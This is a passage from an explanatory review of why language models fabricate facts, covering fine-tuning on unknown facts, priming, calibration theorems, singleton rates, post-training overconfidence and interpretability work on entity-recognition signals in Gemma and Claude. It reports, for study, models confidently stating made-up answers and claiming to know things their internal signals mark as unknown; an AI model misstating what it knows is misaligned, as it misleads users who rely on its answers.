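Under the blind-guess hypothesis, a habit of answering should not affect the model's recall of well-known facts, because the model guesses only when a question is unfamiliar. A model trained on a million random codes could learn to name a country whenever it sees a new code and still keep all its old knowledge. It would score perfectly on Milan and other real places, so testing it on them would not reveal the habit.

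A researcher could test this by asking the models trained on invented names and random codes about names and codes they had never seen. Before that training, the models would need some practice in saying "I don't know", so that a change could be detected. If the habit explanation of fabrication is right, both kinds of training should make the models say it less often, though perhaps mostly on questions about similar subjects. Interference alone gives no reason to expect that training on codes would make a model less likely to say it doesn't know a code.

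The existing evidence on refusals favours a habit of answering. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, unknown claims in the training answers made refusals rare. If the new facts had caused errors by disturbing old knowledge, refusals should have become more common.

Self-distillation is therefore unlikely to stop fabrication. The teacher has seen only questions with answers, and the student still learns to answer thousands of questions that the base model had no information about. If the teacher makes up an answer to an unfamiliar question, keeping the student close to the teacher preserves the fabrication.

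### Why other kinds of question suffer

Gekhman and colleagues took the loss of accuracy on relations missing from the training data as a sign of a general habit of answering. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test for this loss, because their held-out questions came from the same four relations as the training questions and their invented facts all concerned one relation. Their account doesn't easily explain it either. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece", but "Greece" is unlikely to outscore a person's name when the question is who founded a company. Random noise in the scores could still cause some errors.

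In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two thirds of these people, so that it learned their details, and held back the rest. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When they replaced the pretrained people with held-back ones for just one attribute, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people who were in the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes, and fell more on questions about real people and places.

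The share of unknown facts in the whole dataset predicted the damage poorly. If the dataset kept some known facts about an attribute, the damage stayed fairly small until most of the facts about that attribute were unknown. If it kept none, even a few unknown facts did severe damage. A dataset with few unknown facts overall can therefore still do a lot of damage through a single topic.

Dang and colleagues traced the errors to attention, as Ghosal and colleagues had done a year earlier. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the other words in the question. The errors could therefore spread to other questions containing those words. To test this, Dang and colleagues wrote variants of their reasoning tasks that changed the wording, the meaning or both. They trained the model on unknown facts in the original task and measured the drop in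 accuracy on each variant.

| Wording | Meaning | Tokens shared with the original | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. The questions in the 2024 experiment were short and formulaic, so shared wording could have spread the errors to new relations. Nobody has tested this on those questions, but it would explain the spread without assuming that the model learned a general habit of ignoring its knowledge.

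This explanation also fits how easily the damage could be undone. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then finished with a batch of known facts that made up 20 per cent of the data. The model became nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, while mixing in the same known facts at random helped much less. Accuracy recovered even on attributes missing from the final batch, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge it had stopped using.

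The two mechanisms are hard to combine because they make opposite predictions about the random codes. The questions about codes had the same wording as the questions about real places, so if unknown facts always taught the model to neglect the name in the question, training on a million codes should have done great damage. The length of training may explain the difference. Dang and colleagues mostly trained for three passes, too few for the model to memorise most of the unknown facts, so the name was still of little use in predicting the answer. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned every code, which it could do only by using the name in the question. On this reading, neglect of the name comes first and interference between names comes later, but no experiment has tracked both in the same training run.

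A habit of guessing and damage to old knowledge are also harder to tell apart when a model ignores the name in a question. The model has learned to guess from the type of question, and as a result it loses access to facts.

### Facts that spread too far

A model can also make errors by applying a new fact to subjects where it doesn't belong. The model is then generalising the fact itself, whereas Schulman was concerned with a model that generalises a habit of answering.

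Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that valid and false inferences from newly learned facts come from the same mechanism. Suppose a model learns during fine-tuning that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may then infer that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. If it instead learns that Alice lives in Paris and programs in Java, it may infer that Raul also programs in Java, which is a fabrication.

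To test this, the researchers assigned each invented person one of five facts, such as a city, and paired each of the five with a second fact, such as a language. The training data included both facts for 20 per cent of the people and only the first for the rest. They then checked where the matching second fact ranked among ten candidate answers for the people whose second fact was left out. A rank of 0 means the model ranked it first, and picking at random among the five answers of the right type would give an average rank of 2.

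On the true pairs of cities and languages, all five models averaged 0.13 or lower. On four sets of arbitrary pairs, such as sports and kinds of music, 17 of the 20 results were below 2, with many below 1. The models therefore usually picked up an association that had no basis outside the training data. Their advantage on the true pairs is somewhat inflated, because they already knew from pretraining which language people speak in Paris. One exception to the effect was Qwen-2-7B, which averaged 4.55 on cities paired with the wrong languages, no better than a random ordering of all ten candidates.

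Huang and colleagues prove that a very small network, with one attention layer, can behave this way. The layer's output depends on the product of two matrices. If training adjusts the matrices separately, it favours solutions that reuse one pattern for everyone who lives in Paris. If the matrices are merged into one before training, the network can represent the same solutions, but training favours one that leaves the entries for Raul's language at zero, because no example required them.

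Suppose that for each city, m_train people come with both facts and m_test people with only the first. With separate matrices, and under some further conditions, the lead of the inferred answer over any other is at least

min( √(m_train / m_test), 1 )

on a scale where the lead for a training example is at least 1. With 4 people of the first kind and 16 of the second, that is √(4/16), or 0.5. With the merged matrix, the inferred answer has no lead over the other languages. The formula contains nothing about whether living in Paris is a reason for speaking French or using Java, so a few coincidences are enough to produce an inference. The proof covers a simplified attention layer and holds its attention pattern fixed, so it shows that ordinary training can produce such errors and leaves open how often large models make them for this reason.

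This kind of fabrication can arise without false or obscure demonstrations, since Alice may really use Java. The model bases its answer about Raul on something it has learned about him, so the answer is not a blind guess. Zucchet and colleagues' models became overconfident about people outside their training data and may have made related errors, but in that data no detail about a person was meant to predict any other.

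Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found new information spreading in ways that are harder to call inference. They trained models on one strange text at a time, including a passage about hurricanes that associates joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that passage, the model suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

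*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that after a model learned a false date for the arrival of mammals, 79 million years ago, it also used 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled.

Sun and colleagues call this priming and measured it with 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords. The score for each text is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. A high score can still mean a low probability, since a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a hundredfold increase. The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword had been in its text. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little priming above that. Three presentations of a text, spaced among other training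 data, were enough to produce this pattern. Priming was much weaker across themes, so learning about vermilion had little effect on questions about countries or jobs.

Two remedies reduced priming while the model still learned the text. Rewriting the passage so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps lowered the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the parameter changes lowered it by 96 per cent in PaLM 2. Sun and colleagues don't know why the second remedy works or what causes priming. Priming grew along with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

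Similar subjects can't fully explain priming, because questions about joy and polluted water have little in common except that both ask for a colour. Priming looks more like a push towards one answer on every question of that type. The experiment with invented towns probably wouldn't have detected such a push because, unlike most real fine-tuning data, it used each country about equally often, so the pushes towards different countries would have largely cancelled out.

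## Would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

Base models fabricate before any fine-tuning, so the habits and interference that come from fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining text contains many errors, which are an obvious possible cause. To separate their effect from other causes, theorists have considered text with no errors. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a model trained on such text will still make certain kinds of false statements if its probabilities match the text well enough. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer prompts and sometimes abstain.

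### Two models that never err

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Neither does one that picks a document at random from its error-free training text and repeats it word for word. A proof that models make errors therefore needs an assumption that excludes these two.

A model that always abstains and a model that only repeats its training corpus both fail at density estimation, which is the task in pretraining. The loss on a sentence is infinite when the model gives it zero probability. The first model gives zero probability to every informative sentence, including those in its training text. The second fits its corpus as well as any model can, but it hasn't generalised, so its loss is infinite on any sentence outside the corpus.

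A model that had learned the exact distribution of true text would state no falsehoods, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of text. A model trained on less text has to assign some probability to statements it hasn't seen. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, some of that probability goes to false ones.

### The "Is it valid?" test

To calculate how often such a model would state falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier is given a plausible statement and must label it valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid and appear in the same proportions as in the training distribution. The other half are errors, with every plausible error equally likely.

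Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. The bound is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for most kinds of fact, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text, which makes it a crude measure of miscalibration.

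Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and cannot abstain. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies all 365 dates as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

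The proof covers the two ways of getting a test item wrong. One is to classify a false statement as valid, which happens when the model's probability of generating it is above the threshold. Each such statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these statements more than twice as often as they appear in the test.

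True statements at or below the threshold are wrongly classified as errors. Suppose they make up a share b of the training distribution, and so b/2 of the test. The model must give all statements at or below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V| of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the total. The false ones therefore receive at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

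The bound is also consistent with a model that repeats its corpus and makes no errors. Suppose the corpus covers 80 per cent of what people write on some subject. The model gives the other 20 per cent a probability of zero and misclassifies it, so err_iiv is 0.1. It puts all of its probability on statements that make up only 80 per cent of the text, so δ is 0.2. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 0.2, which is zero.

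A model like this is badly calibrated, and pretraining works against that. Suppose a model gives 90 per cent of its probability to statements above the threshold, but they make up only 80 per cent of real text. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the average loss at s = 1 is 0.9 − 0.8, which is δ. Because the slope is positive, making s slightly less than 1 would lower the loss. A network flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment will have made it by the end of training, and base models are often well calibrated.

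The proof doesn't assume that the model produces one token at a time. A model that generated whole documents at once would face the same bound if it fitted the text equally well. The errors that build up after a first wrong word are in addition to those the bound covers.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only if we can estimate how badly a model would do on the test. Kalai and Vempala showed how to do this for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts because they follow no pattern. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can work out a systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, by learning the rule behind it.

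For arbitrary facts, the important quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next statement drawn from the same source is not in the training text. Alan Turing's estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the size of the sample. Suppose a text contains ten birthday statements, six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten appear once, so the estimate is 20 per cent. This works because a statement removed at random from the ten can stand in for the next one to arrive. It is new to the remaining text only if it had no other copy, and the chance of that is two in ten.

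Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. Kalai and colleagues call their version the singleton rate, which counts questions with an answer and ignores any "I don't know" in the text. According to their rule of thumb, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong.

The step from the missing mass to the error rate relies on the fact that a birthday absent from the training text can't influence training. We can therefore treat it as if it were picked at random after training. However the model has classified the 365 dates, it will on average get half of the test wrong for this person. The bound doubles this error, so the contribution from unseen birthdays equals the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

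The full theorem subtracts several small terms. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the true answer and "I don't know". For birthdays, 2/|E| is about 0.5 per cent. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent and δ is zero, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18.9 per cent, but a million guarantee only 7.7 per cent, and ten thousand guarantee nothing. The rule of thumb therefore suits very large collections of text.

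The rate also weights questions by how often they come up in the text, rather than counting each person equally. Einstein's birthday appears often and models seldom get it wrong, while an unknown person's may appear only in an obituary. A user who asks mostly about obscure people will see a higher error rate than the singleton rate suggests.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be much higher, by describing a calibrated model that nearly meets it. This model memorises every answer in the text. For each question whose answer isn't in the text, it abstains at the rate found in the text for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its behaviour on these questions is what one would expect from Kang and colleagues' blind guess.

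More text doesn't necessarily help either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many naturally occurring collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training text, which leaves more facts with a single mention.

### Errors the bound doesn't explain

In 2023, a US court fined lawyers 5,000 dollars for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up. Invented references are among the best-known fabrications, but Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no reason to expect them. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, in catalogues, on the writers' own web pages and in other people's bibliographies, so few would be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store all of them along with everything else, in which case a better architecture or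 a database could help.

The singleton bound also doesn't cover systematic facts, although models get many of them wrong. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model. V3 receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got around this by spelling the word out letter by letter, and correctly counted one D.

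The Is-It-Valid bound still applies to poor models. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the two words before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so if both sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding text doesn't have this problem, so errors with this cause should become rarer as models improve, but errors about arbitrary facts missing from the training data should not.

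Even for arbitrary facts, the theorem allows a model to avoid fabrication if its miscalibration, δ, is large enough. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, abstains on everything else, and so never fabricates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and argue that so many errors survive later training because grading rewards guesses. The title of the 2024 paper is easy to misread, because its "must" applies only to calibrated models.

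### When an unseen statement might be true

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem also assumes regularity, which means that after training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. They relax this somewhat but acknowledge that it may fail for facts with a mild pattern. For example, a model could learn that a person eats the same lunch every day and make fewer errors. Real documents also contain several related facts, which might lower the error rate in ways the theorem leaves out.

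Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that these assumptions make discovery practically impossible. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones and nothing distinguishes them, a model has almost no chance of finding a new truth. In science, however, existing evidence makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others.

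They therefore add a "frontier" of statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The expected ratio of true to false statements among the frontier statements a model generates then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If no frontier statement is more than 20 per cent likely to be true, the model should generate at least four false ones for every true one. Better evidence improves the ratio, but a model that proposes uncertain statements will always produce some false ones.

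To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given elements and properties. They kept the number of training examples the same but varied, from 0 to 100 per cent, the share whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the models more often found the formulas of materials added to a public database after the snapshot used for training. This also happened when they held the number of different combinations fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it. For new materials from the same snapshot, gpt-oss-20b made both correct and false proposals more often as the share rose.

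Training three or five times on the same data made calibration worse when singletons were common, and the singleton share then no longer affected the number of discoveries. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment tests the theorem only loosely because a combination of elements is much broader than a single fact. It still suggests that eliminating fabrication by confining a model to statements it has seen would also stop it from producing new statements that happen to be true.

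### Testing the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the original theorem. They started with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on film records with six parts: an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, the genre and the year. A bigram model can easily produce a false record by splicing true ones together. After "drama", for instance, it may produce a year that followed "drama" in another film's record.

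Miao and Kearns changed how often records were repeated, so that the singleton rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and had each model generate 10,000 records. The share of false records rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent, half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. The singleton rate is therefore a poor forecast of how many errors a particular model will make, even when it correctly predicts which of two datasets will produce more.

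They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5 and 99.8 per cent. The models learned faster and again made fewer false statements when more of the biographies were repeated.

If good calibration forces errors, deliberately miscalibrating a model should reduce them. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a random 5 per cent of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, the share of false statements fell by roughly 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the false statements remained.

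The effect of repeating training examples depends heavily on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, which generate text in the same way as today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end of training increased the number of false statements, while repeating them at the beginning reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. In effect, repetition makes a model slightly more like the one that only recites its corpus.

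These models are tiny by current standards and the biographies are artificial, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models trained on real text. The test was also not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the article for the journal that published it.

### Being right or being complete

Another line of theory doesn't use probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list of possible languages, each an infinite set of valid strings. It then reveals the language's strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string that the adversary hasn't shown. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

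Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always succeed at producing valid strings if the list is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for many such lists, no algorithm can do the much harder task of identifying which language the adversary picked.

For example, let language k consist of the multiples of k, and suppose the adversary has shown 6, 12, 18, 30, 42 and 54. These fit languages 1, 2, 3 and 6. An algorithm that always picks the first language that fits will settle on language 1, the whole numbers. If this is wrong, no later example will correct it, because the adversary shows only valid strings and they are all whole numbers. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes this problem.

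Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, summarised in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), avoids it by building a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before. Here the chain is the multiples of 1, of 2 and of 6. The algorithm takes its next string from the last language it has reached in the chain, and might produce 24, which is valid in all four languages. In general, the true language eventually joins the chain, and every language after it is contained in it, so any string from those languages is valid.

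The algorithm lacks breadth, meaning that it can leave out valid strings. If the adversary had picked the even numbers, the algorithm would leave out 8 and 10 for as long as all the examples were multiples of 6. On some lists, it never produces more than a vanishing share of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every successful algorithm must lack breadth in this way, as Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) note in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that this is true for a large family of language models. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text will either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

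The severity of this trade-off depends on how much breadth is required. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that, for every countable list of languages, covers at least half of the language and makes only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, and these could make up the other half. Errors become unavoidable only when the model has to be complete or nearly complete.

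Panigrahi and colleagues ask what happens if an algorithm may keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. An algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but after a million steps it has made only 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, and the share keeps falling towards zero. They prove that some collections of languages can be learned only if such errors are allowed. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection that an algorithm can learn at that rate but at no lower one. Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth, since for one of their collections the share of the language that the algorithm produces stays at zero whatever the error rate.

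All of these collections are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite numbered list can't include all their members. The languages that computer programs can define are countable, because every program is a finite string of symbols, so these results don't show that errors are unavoidable in those languages.

Arbitrary facts lead to an uncountable collection, at least in an idealised world with infinitely many people, each of whom may have any birthday. An algorithm that has to keep naming new people's birthdays will then keep making errors, as expected from Kalai and Vempala's theorem. It can avoid these errors if the language also contains sentences such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday", because it can write a new one for each person. Its output then stays valid but is almost completely uninformative. The game doesn't penalise this because the algorithm, unlike a pretrained model, doesn't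 have to match how often people write each sentence.

The game also has no deadline. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave an algorithm that is always right after a number of examples that depends only on the list, but for an infinite list, success may come arbitrarily late. A theorem about the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on a fixed amount of text will be right.

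### Falsehoods already in the text

Real pretraining text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push error rates above the bounds they derived. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions from such text. In 2021, larger models generally did worse on it than smaller ones. This makes sense if the models were copying, because a model that fits its training text more closely also reproduces its common mistakes more accurately.

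In this theory, copied falsehoods and made-up birthdays have almost opposite causes. A calibrated model repeats a popular misconception because it appears in the text many times, while a made-up birthday comes from the part of the distribution that the text covers worst. Removing false documents would reduce the copying but would not supply the missing birthdays.

The 2021 trend is not an inevitable result of model size. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, made models less likely to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The pretraining text usually contains the correct answers to these. Many writers have explained that cracking one's knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, so a model may have learned this along with the popular belief, and developers only have to make the correct answer more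 probable. If a person's birthday isn't in the text, the model hasn't learned a correct answer, and it can avoid guessing only by looking the date up or saying that it doesn't know.

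## Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model can say "I don't know" in the right places only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Imitation training never explicitly teaches this distinction, because well-informed demonstrators state an answer the same way whether or not the model knows it. The model may therefore lack the signal, or it may have a usable one that doesn't affect what it writes. Developers would have to create the signal in the first case, but in the second they would only have to connect it to the model's output.

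The training loss gives some reason to expect that a model can distinguish recalling a fact from guessing. A model lowers its loss by concentrating probability on a stored fact when it has one and spreading probability over the common answers when it doesn't. To do both, it has to distinguish the two cases.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models can tell when they are guessing in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, before seeing any proposed answer. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The trained models' predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated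 there.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that instruction tuning (fine-tuning a base model to follow requests) and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups answers by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 of them right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

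*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent and calibration error by 13.1 per cent (apparently percentage points). Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 to calibration error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* mentions as a possible reason that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Supervised fine-tuning could encourage this, since a well-informed demonstrator wrote all the assistant's responses in the training data.

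Most released chat models have gone through both imitation and some form of preference training, so comparing one with its base model doesn't show which stage made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages for one family based on Mistral 7B. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

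The proposed explanation is that imitation uses a proper loss, meaning one that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. In the birth-year example, where 1931 had a 40 per cent chance of being right and 1932 a 25 per cent chance, imitation favours giving 1931 a probability of 0.40. Now suppose training instead pays one point for each correct answer, and the model chooses 1931 with probability p and 1932 otherwise. Its expected score is

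0.40p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.15p

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. The model ends up certain of an answer that is right 40 per cent of the time. DPO doesn't use this exact score, but its loss isn't proper either.

Supervised fine-tuning may still be partly responsible for overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU's exam questions regardless of the dataset. A proper loss favours calibration on questions like those in the training data, and exam questions may be too different from the demonstrations. Smoothing the training targets, so that the demonstrated token no longer has a probability of exactly 1, reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

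Post-training does not always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the post-trained Qwen3 models better calibrated than their base versions, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. The post-trained models were also better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. The effect evidently depends on the training recipe.

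Poor calibration can also be easy to repair. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 25.2 per cent on medical questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced this to 5.4 per cent by using a base model to adjust the model's confidence. The same method cut GPT-4o's error from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent, with the much smaller Gemma 3 12B as the base model.

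To abstain well, a model needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 60 per cent of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 60 per cent has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

The model also needs to put that confidence into words, and whether it does so accurately can depend on how the question is phrased. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but responded that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model responded that it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

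### How a familiar name unlocks an answer

Looking inside the network avoids relying on the model's words. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched the activations of Google's open Gemma 2 models for signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

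x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation vector, each d is a direction, b is a constant, and most of the coefficients a are zero. A direction is active when its coefficient is above zero. Many directions correspond to something a person can recognise.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each direction, they subtracted the share of unknown subjects that activated it from the share of known ones. A direction active on 90 per cent of known subjects and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a signal that worked for all four types of subject, they picked the direction whose lowest score across the types was highest. They picked a direction for unknown subjects in the same way, with the subtraction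 reversed.

Both directions were in the middle layers. One was active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The other, the "unknown" direction, was active on "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". It was also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training period.

These directions came from the base model, so pretraining alone had already produced the distinction. Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the chat version uses it. They added a multiple of a direction to the activations at the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

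x_new = x + αd

They chose α so that the added vector was about twice as large as the activation vector. The smallest chat model normally refused some of 100 questions about unknown subjects and answered the others. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost all of them, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

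Such a large push could disrupt a model whatever its direction, so the researchers also added ten random directions for comparison. In another test, they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Together, these tests are good evidence that the chat model's refusals depend on the signal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

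The signal also affects recall. Some heads, which are components of the attention layers, carry facts from the name to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known ones. Ghosal et al. and Dang et al. had observed a similar loss of attention to names after fine-tuning on poorly known facts.

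The chat model made much less use of the signal when asked about its own knowledge. It leaned towards "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", or the same question about another unknown subject, even though its internal signal marked the name as unrecognised. Adding either direction moved its answers the expected way, but only slightly when the subject was unknown.

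*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how internal features influence one another in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It identifies a circuit that leads the model to decline to answer by default. As VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports, a question about something the model knows activates a group of features that inhibit this circuit, and the model answers. If nothing in the question is familiar, the circuit stays active and the model declines.

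Fabrication occurs when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. For example, a footballer might appear in hundreds of published line-ups while his birthday appears nowhere. His name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, so the model gives a plausible date even though it has no stored birthday. Asking about a completely obscure footballer would be safer, because his name would not suppress the refusal.

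The researchers tested the pathway by asking Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. Claude declined to answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they then injected signals of familiarity into the model's internal activity, and it began to hallucinate. The question was the same both times, so the added familiarity must have caused the change.

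### Recognising a name or knowing the answer

A signal about a name is only a rough guide to individual facts, because a model may have stored someone's profession but not their spouse's name. Ferrando and colleagues' labels were also approximate, since a lucky guess could help a subject count as known. The researchers warn that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts about named things.

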